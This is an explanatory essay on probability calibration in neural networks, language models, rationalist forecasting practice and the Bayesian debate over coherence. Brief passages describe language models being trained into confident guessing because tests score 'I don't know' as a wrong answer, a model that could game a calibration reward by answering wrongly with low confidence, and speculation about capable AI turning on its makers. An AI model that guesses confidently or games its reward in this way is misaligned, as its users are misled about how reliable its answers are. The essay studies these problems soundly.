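The measure also usually covers only the model's top answer. Suppose a network labels 100 photos, each time giving 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "fox", and the photos actually show 60 cats, 10 dogs and 30 foxes. The ECE is zero because "cat" was right 60% of the time, although the other two probabilities were badly wrong. Researchers call this weaker property top-label calibration. It is enough for someone who acts only on the top answer, but a doctor deciding whether to test for the second most likely disease needs that disease's probability to be right too. The psychologists' half-range task also covers only the chosen answer, but this loses no information because the task has two options and the probability of one determines the probability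 of the other.

### Did better networks become worse calibrated?

The belief that neural networks were well calibrated lasted about twelve years. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer LeNet, a type of network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet, a newer type. Both sorted small colour photos into 100 categories.

| Network | Wrong answers | ECE before scaling | ECE after temperature scaling |
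|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |

The newer network made far fewer mistakes but was much more overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that ECE rose as they made networks deeper or wider, and when they weakened weight decay, a training technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small. They suggested a mechanism but did not claim it was the cause. Training rewards a good logarithmic score on the training photos. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those photos correctly, it can improve its score only by moving its probabilities closer to 100%, which makes it overconfident on new photos. In one training run, the error rate on new photos fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on those photos got worse.

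After temperature scaling removed most of the miscalibration, the ResNet was both more accurate and better calibrated than the LeNet. A formula with thousands of adjustable numbers did worse than no correction, raising the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the small set of photos used to tune it. Temperature scaling adjusts only a single number, so its success suggests that the network's miscalibration was mostly general overconfidence.

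It then became standard to write that modern neural networks are overconfident. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated, some even without temperature scaling. Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher calibration error, but the difference was small compared with their gain in accuracy. On photos unlike the training photos, such as blurred or pixelated ones, the larger models were better calibrated.

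Minderer and colleagues couldn't explain the differences between model families by size or amount of training data, and suspect that the design of the network matters. Their results contradict the general rule that people had drawn from the 2017 measurements, but not the measurements themselves. Mattei and Loureiro still cite both papers for the statement that classifiers' probabilities are generally overconfident.

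### What counts as a language model's confidence?

A language model has several sets of probabilities to check, whereas an image classifier has one obvious set. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary. These token probabilities concern the next piece of text, not the truth of a claim. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and neither figure would be its confidence in the fact. Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because a researcher can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. But if the model first writes out its reasoning and ends with "the answer should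 be C", the probability of C as the next token is bound to be high whether or not the reasoning was good. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes in its answer, as in "I am 80% sure". The third signal is behaviour, which includes hedging with phrases like "I think", expressing doubt and declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one signal and poorly calibrated on another, so the claim that a model is calibrated means little unless it specifies which signal was measured. Most users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and hedging.

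Developers build a language model in two main stages, and calibration tends to get worse in the second. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and training rewards it with a logarithmic score. This is a proper scoring rule, so one would hope for good calibration. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward whole answers, often according to human ratings, to turn the model into a useful assistant. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented the resulting loss of calibration. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's account of the finding, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, which then harms their calibration even when it improves their accuracy.

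One likely reason is that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who train models for high test scores end up teaching them to guess confidently. Human raters may also prefer answers that sound sure.

Few developers publish figures that would show whether this has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and found results on dozens of tests but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and newer models have appeared since.

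Searching such reports for "calibration" can also mislead, because the word doesn't always refer to probabilities. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes improvements in the "timing and calibration of its engagement with potentially harmful requests", where the word seems to mean responding in proportion to the situation.

### Giving the quiz to language models

Michael and colleagues, including Don Moore, who had divided human overconfidence into three kinds, quizzed 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether a supplied answer was made up. On science questions and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the mix of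 questions, as it does for people.

To control the difficulty, Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval. The test provides a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for whatever age the model predicts. This removes one of the statistical objections to the hard-easy effect in people, because the score compares confidence with a known probability, so a lucky or unlucky run of answers can't affect it.

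The effect still appeared. On the hardest version, within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

These averages combine five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were almost equally good, with a 54.2% chance of being right for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. But the reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and the chat models 66.5%, and ECE was .037 for the reasoning models and .150 for the chat models. The worst-calibrated model was Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, whose confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

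Reasoning alone may not explain the difference, since the chat group also contained the smaller and older models. Mattei and Loureiro, citing other work, list step-by-step reasoning among the things that damage a language model's calibration. The two findings may not conflict, because LifeEval measures only a model's stated confidence. The life tables may also have been in the training data, and questions about lifespans are unusual because a model can look up or calculate the right level of doubt.

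### Faithful calibration

Some researchers now call a model *faithfully* calibrated if the confidence its words express matches its internal confidence, regardless of how often its answers are correct.

Researchers cannot measure a model's internal confidence directly, so they estimate it from consistency. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how many of the new responses contradict a given sentence. If one in ten does, the model's estimated confidence in that sentence is 90%. A model that answers a question with the same wrong city every time and never hedges is perfectly faithful, but its calibration could hardly be worse by the meteorologists' definition, because it is always wrong.

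Earlier studies compared a model's hedges with how human readers interpret them. Liu and Cohan set an easier standard, under which "perhaps" may stand for any level of confidence as long as the model uses it consistently. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase for 13 models on 11 sets of questions, and checked whether that average predicted the model's confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by .11 on new questions from the same set and by .26 on questions from other sets. Predictions for all the other models were also less accurate on other sets, though for some the difference was small.

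Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation between orderings fell from .88 to .27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reader can learn much more from whether this model hedged than from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

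### Why researchers report discrimination as well

A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Several papers from 2026 therefore report a measure of discrimination alongside ECE, usually AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and .5 is no better than chance.

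*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. About half of the answers were correct overall. The paper compared several ways of assigning confidence to them.

| How the confidence is assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | .00 | .25 | .50 |
| The chance of success on that question, whatever the answer | .01 | .17 | .83 |
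| 100% or 0% at random, with 100% more often on easier questions | .33 | .33 | .67 |

The first method has a perfect ECE, although its confidence scores do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is possible because ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, ranks the second method above the first. The second method does well on all three measures, but it gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Its AUROC reflects only how well it separates easy questions from hard ones. Xia and colleagues therefore propose also checking whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does.

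Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since it reflects only the ranking of the answers. Which measure matters more depends on how the confidence will be used. A hospital needs only the ranking to send the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a doctor, but it needs accurate confidence values to weigh the risk of a wrong diagnosis against the cost of a test.

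The second row of the table also describes about the best a model can do before it starts on a question. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. It compares the first number with the share of several attempts at the question that succeed, and the second with whether the particular answer is correct. Both penalties are the squared error, as in Brier's score of 1950. On a set of mathematics problems, this method cut a small model's ECE by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once, and gave the best Brier score and AUROC. Finlay and colleagues kept a separate reward for correct answers, because a model trained only for calibration could do well by always answering wrongly with very low confidence.

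## Rationalist practice and the Bayesian dispute

Rationalists treat calibration as a personal skill to practise and score. Their community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, and LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009. Members often write their own questions, state their own probabilities and mark their own results. This makes calibration easy to practise, but it also makes a good result easier to get.

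LessWrong's *Calibration* page gives the meteorologists' definition and warns against confusing calibration with accuracy. In its example, person A chooses between two options, is 60% confident each time and is right 60% of the time, which is perfect calibration. Person B is 99% confident and right 90% of the time, so B is more accurate but less well calibrated. The table scores both people and shows how little B's miscalibration can matter. Lower is better for both scores, and the last two rows change only B's stated confidence.

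| Person | Confidence | Share right | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | .24 | .67 |
| B | 99% | 90% | .098 | .47 |
| B, if calibrated | 90% | 90% | .09 | .33 |
| B, if bolder still | 99.9% | 90% | .10 | .69 |

B beats A easily on both scores. Overconfidence worsens B's Brier score by only .008, but it worsens B's logarithmic score by .14, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more. At 99.9% confidence, B would do worse than A on the logarithmic score, and about as badly as someone who answered 50% to everything.

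### Yudkowsky's essay

Much of this was already in Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), which he wrote before LessWrong existed. He complains that people who call themselves "98% certain" that canola oil has more omega-3 than olive oil are only reporting a strong feeling. He would accept the figure if they expected to be wrong about twice in a hundred similar questions that were equally difficult and independent of each other. Being right too often is also a fault. Someone who says 98% a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have said 99.5%.

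Yudkowsky divides the score into calibration and discrimination, and shows how better discrimination can outweigh worse calibration. If you answer 50% to each of ten questions, while he gives 90% to his preferred answer each time and gets eight right, you are perfectly calibrated and he is overconfident. But you gave the ten results together a probability of about .001 (.5<sup>10</sup>), while he gave them about .004 (.9<sup>8</sup> × .1<sup>2</sup>). If he had said 80% each time, he would have given them nearly .007.

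Yudkowsky misuses "discrimination" once. He writes that a simple transformation can fix poor calibration "by decreasing discrimination", as when a listener hears "million-to-one" from someone who is right 90% of the time and reads it as "nine-to-one". This relabelling lowers sharpness but leaves the forecaster just as good at telling true from false. Yudkowsky himself goes on to separate "claimed" from "actual" discrimination.

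He prefers the logarithmic score to squared error because it gives the same total however one divides up the predictions. If a coin lands heads twice, a forecaster who gave heads 50% each time loses one bit per toss, or two in total, and one who gave the pair of heads 25% also loses two bits. Under squared error, the first forecaster's penalty is .25 per toss, or .50 in total, while the second's is .5625.

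### Games and yearly records

People practice calibration with games and exercises. In April 2025 LessWrong listed ten exercises that still worked and seven that were dead or unmaintained. Two of the working ones came from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to the rationalist community, had a calibration game built for its staff and then released it to the public.

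Many of these games use trivia, and some rationalists have wondered whether practice on trivia helps with anything else. In *How to Measure Anything*, the consultant Douglas Hubbard describes training people on questions such as the air distance from Los Angeles to New York. The forum post *Does "calibrated probability assessment" training work?* asks for published evidence that such practice improves real forecasts. Its writer had asked Hubbard, who suggested his own book, a Wikipedia page that cites it, and *Superforecasting*. Hubbard reports one test from 1997, in which 16 IT analysts he had trained were close to perfectly calibrated on 20 predictions about their industry, while 16 of their clients were very overconfident. But nobody assigned the training at random, and the analysts may have known the industry better. The psychologists' experiments on transfer are not much more encouraging.

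A public record of real predictions avoids the problem of transfer. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has published and graded predictions every year since 2014. They cover politics, technology, his friends' relationships and his own habits. To group them, he restates every prediction below 50% as its opposite, so a 20% chance that an event will happen becomes an 80% chance that it won't. The table combines the counts in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

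| Stated probability | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 95% or 99% | too few to count | 8 of 8 (100%) |

Alexander's 2021 predictions were very well calibrated. His stated probabilities implied about 74 correct predictions out of 103, and he got 76. Even the 60% row is consistent with good calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 13 right out of 22, give or take two or three. His Brier score for the year was about .17.

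Alexander's readers argue every year about whether the 50% row of his results means anything. He gave a 50% chance that GameStop's share price would stay above $100, which is the same forecast as a 50% chance that it wouldn't, so rewording the forecast changes whether it counts as correct. Yudkowsky counts both sides of each question, which automatically makes every 50% forecast calibrated. Excluding the 50% row reduces Alexander's overconfidence in 2020 from about ten percentage points to eight.

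Alexander also chose the questions. For 2019 he gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field. If any of them led, one of the four forecasts would come true, close to the stated 20%, even if he had no idea which of the four was strongest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader who reviews Alexander's predictions each year, accepts that calibration matters but writes in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* that it "is a small part of making good predictions". A LessWrong user who compared overall scores for 2021 found that prediction markets did best, followed by Mowshowitz and then Alexander, although Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's numbers before giving his own.

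Forecasting contests give everyone the same questions, rather than letting people choose their own, and rank them by overall score. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that the blogger placed 218th out of 4,557 with a Brier score of .21 on 32 questions, while the entrants' combined forecast scored a better .17. The blogger scored .12 in another contest that year, mostly because the questions were easier.

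### What calibration is for, and what the word slides into

LessWrong's case for calibration is mainly practical. If a person who says 90% but is right 70% of the time stakes $8 to win $1, she expects an average gain of ten cents but faces an average loss of $1.70. The same mistake spoils decisions outside betting, such as how much time to leave for a train. Alexander has defended calibration as one of the few tests available for personal questions, such as whether he would be happier in a different job, because no market will price them.

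LessWrong adds that a person known to be calibrated can pass on useful information, and that knowing how sure you are helps you choose what to find out next. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* makes a related argument for giving probabilities as numbers instead of words. Forecasters can't build a track record with phrases like "slight chance of showers", because no weather would prove them wrong. A listener who knows a speaker's record can correct for miscalibration, as Yudkowsky expects his own listeners to do when he says 90% and is right 80% of the time. Listeners who don't know the record can't do this, so they benefit most from a speaker who is already calibrated.

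Everyday usage in the community is looser than this. One commenter writes that even "well calibrated" people do badly at the extremes, where events they give 1% can happen 20% of the time. By LessWrong's definition those people are badly calibrated, and the commenter seems to mean that they are generally sensible. A summary of one person's AI forecasts for 2025 uses "mixed calibration" to describe their accuracy, because they were somewhat too high on test results and much too low on revenue. The Entropic Thoughts post uses the word in an engineering sense when it describes inflation returning to the level the economy "is calibrated for". In his essay, Yudkowsky criticizes another confusion, the idea that a rational person is a humble one, and calls answering 50% to everything "the cheater's way out".

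Psychologists had been using "calibration" in this sense for decades when a participant in a discussion of how to title LessWrong's page called it the community's own jargon.

### Must a Bayesian be calibrated?

Many rationalists call themselves Bayesians. In the strict version of that view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and the main requirement is coherence, which means that the person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. If they do, nobody can use them to construct a set of bets that the person is certain to lose. In the 1980s statisticians and philosophers argued over whether a coherent person must also be calibrated.

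Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain for the next day, every day, and always knows how her earlier forecasts turned out. Choose some of the days by any rule that doesn't look ahead, for example all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a rainy one. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the share of the chosen days up to day k on which it rained, and π<sub>k</sub> her average forecast for those days. Dawid proves that, if the chosen days never run out, a coherent forecaster must give a probability of 100% to

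$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

She must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The proof treats her forecasts as a series of fair bets. She expects tomorrow's outcome minus tomorrow's forecast to be zero on average, whatever has happened so far, so her errors should cancel out over time.

Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each evening that she thinks the next day has an even chance of exceeding, and 80% of the days exceed it. She may name higher temperatures as she learns more about the weather. But if she is coherent, she has to regard her record as an extraordinary run of luck, and she can't decide that her next "50%" really means 80%. Dawid says that anyone who recalibrates such forecasts is being incoherent.

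Dawid found this hard to accept. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell, forbids giving zero probability to something that could well happen. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer program for medical diagnosis, and change or replace them when they clearly disagree with the facts. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will work better.

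In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepts the theorem but does not find it alarming. Coherence is a weak requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no others is coherent, but other people need not share her confidence that she is well calibrated. Dawid's forecaster would also have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible future discovery, which no person can do. And no finite run of bad forecasts can strictly contradict a statement about an infinite run.

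Kadane's reply seems right about the theorem, but it also shows why coherence can't replace checking. Yudkowsky notes that someone who starts with calibrated probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule will stay calibrated. For example, if two theories each start at 50% and the evidence is ten times as likely under one of them, that theory's probability rises to 91%, and over many such cases the favored theory will be right about ten times in eleven. But coherence doesn't ensure that the starting probabilities are calibrated.

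In *Calibration*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) tries to justify the laws of probability by appealing to frequencies. For example, someone who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance can't be calibrated on both, because the frequencies of rain and no rain must add up to 100%.

### One year at a time

Dawid's result depends on feedback. Alexander makes his yearly predictions all at once and scores them at the end, without feedback in between, so Kadane and Lichtenstein's independence requirement matters for him. He traces most of his 2020 mistakes to expecting the COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and failing to foresee a dispute with the *New York Times*. He wonders whether rare, strange years excuse such mistakes. A forecaster who knows these years will come, but not when, should look slightly underconfident in normal years and very overconfident in strange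 ones.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 73% of someone's predictions come true in nine years out of ten, and 43% in the tenth. The right probability to state is 70%, since .9 × 73% + .1 × 43% = 70%. But a forecaster who states 70% will look miscalibrated every year. The excuse is risky, though, because an overconfident forecaster can use it just as easily. Kadane and Lichtenstein didn't think their theorem explained away the psychologists' findings of overconfidence.

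### Why rewarding calibration backfires

*Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1985) argues against using calibration to judge who forecasts better. Coherent forecasters who get feedback are each sure that they will be calibrated in the long run, so calibration can't be used to choose between them in advance. In the short run, rewarding calibration gives people a reason to misreport what they believe.

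Suppose a forecaster has made ten predictions at 70% and nine have come true, which makes her look underconfident. She now has to forecast three events that she considers almost impossible. If she gives them 70% as well and none of them happens, her record at 70% becomes 9 out of 13, or 69%. Her expected calibration error over all 13 forecasts is then .01, whereas honest forecasts close to zero for the last three would have made it .15. But her Brier score, where lower is better, is .21 instead of .10. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes the incentive to misreport, and checking calibration afterwards does no harm as long as nobody is rewarded for it.

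Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that no rule for correcting a forecaster's probabilities of the form "when she says X%, read Y%" can work for every event if both the old and the new probabilities are to be coherent. For example, if her 80% chance of rain should be 70%, then her 20% chance of no rain should be 30%, and the corrected chances still add up to 100%. But if she gives each of five horses a 20% chance of winning a race, the corrected chances add up to 150%.

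The solution is to let the correction depend on the event, for instance by lowering only her chances of rain. Temperature scaling avoids the problem by adjusting a network's scores for all the classes together. People's stated probabilities may have been incoherent to begin with, in which case a correction could help, but Kadane and Fischhoff warn that it may make things worse when the questions are easier or harder than those used to derive it. They would rather give people prompt feedback so that the probabilities need no correction.

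### What can a record show about a one-off event?

Yudkowsky's test for saying "98%" requires a hundred similar questions. He is among the best-known people warning of a catastrophe caused by AI, which has no obvious set of similar questions. People also dispute whether his other forecasts should count for or against that warning.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, makes the strongest case that past predictions should count. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he notes that most people form their views on AI risk partly by deferring to someone they consider an expert. He thinks this is reasonable, but they then need some way to decide how far to defer. He argues that Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology are mixed, with some dramatic and overconfident failures, and that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve less weight than many people give them.

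Lad makes a more radical, philosophical case against calibration in *The calibration question* (1984). He holds that long-run frequencies have no relevance to the probability of any single event, and that every coherent opinion is well calibrated. A person with a bad record may attribute it to luck, although Lad thinks she must weigh that against the possibility that she didn't know enough. This position may be tenable for someone judging her own reasoning, but it is not much use to Garfinkel's readers, who can't fully check the reasoning and have little besides the track record to judge by.

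Even so, a good record on ordinary questions is weaker evidence than it seems. Alexander got all eight of his 95% and 99% predictions right in 2021, but someone who is right only 90% of the time would have a 43% chance of doing the same. A year of predictions therefore can't show whether his 5% should have been 10%, a difference that matters a great deal for a catastrophe. His predictions about exercise and house guests also draw on knowledge unrelated to AI.

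Forecasts about AI itself are a better guide. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of near-term predictions, partly to check the view that using AI to automate AI research will bring a surge in capabilities and grave risks. The AI Futures Project set out that view in a scenario called *AI 2027* and has since graded its own early predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace on the measures the project could quantify. People who agree about the speed of progress can still disagree about whether very capable systems would turn on their makers, and the 2025 results do little to settle that question.

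Some critics say that warnings of catastrophe can't be tested and so deserve no probability. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* replies that ignoring a warning for this reason amounts to forecasting that the danger is small, without giving a number. The post also proposes reporting an estimate's resilience, meaning how much one expects it to change with further information or thought. A calibration curve groups a 50% forecast for a fair coin with a 50% forecast of an AI catastrophe, although the first is highly resilient and the second might change a lot after a month of reading.
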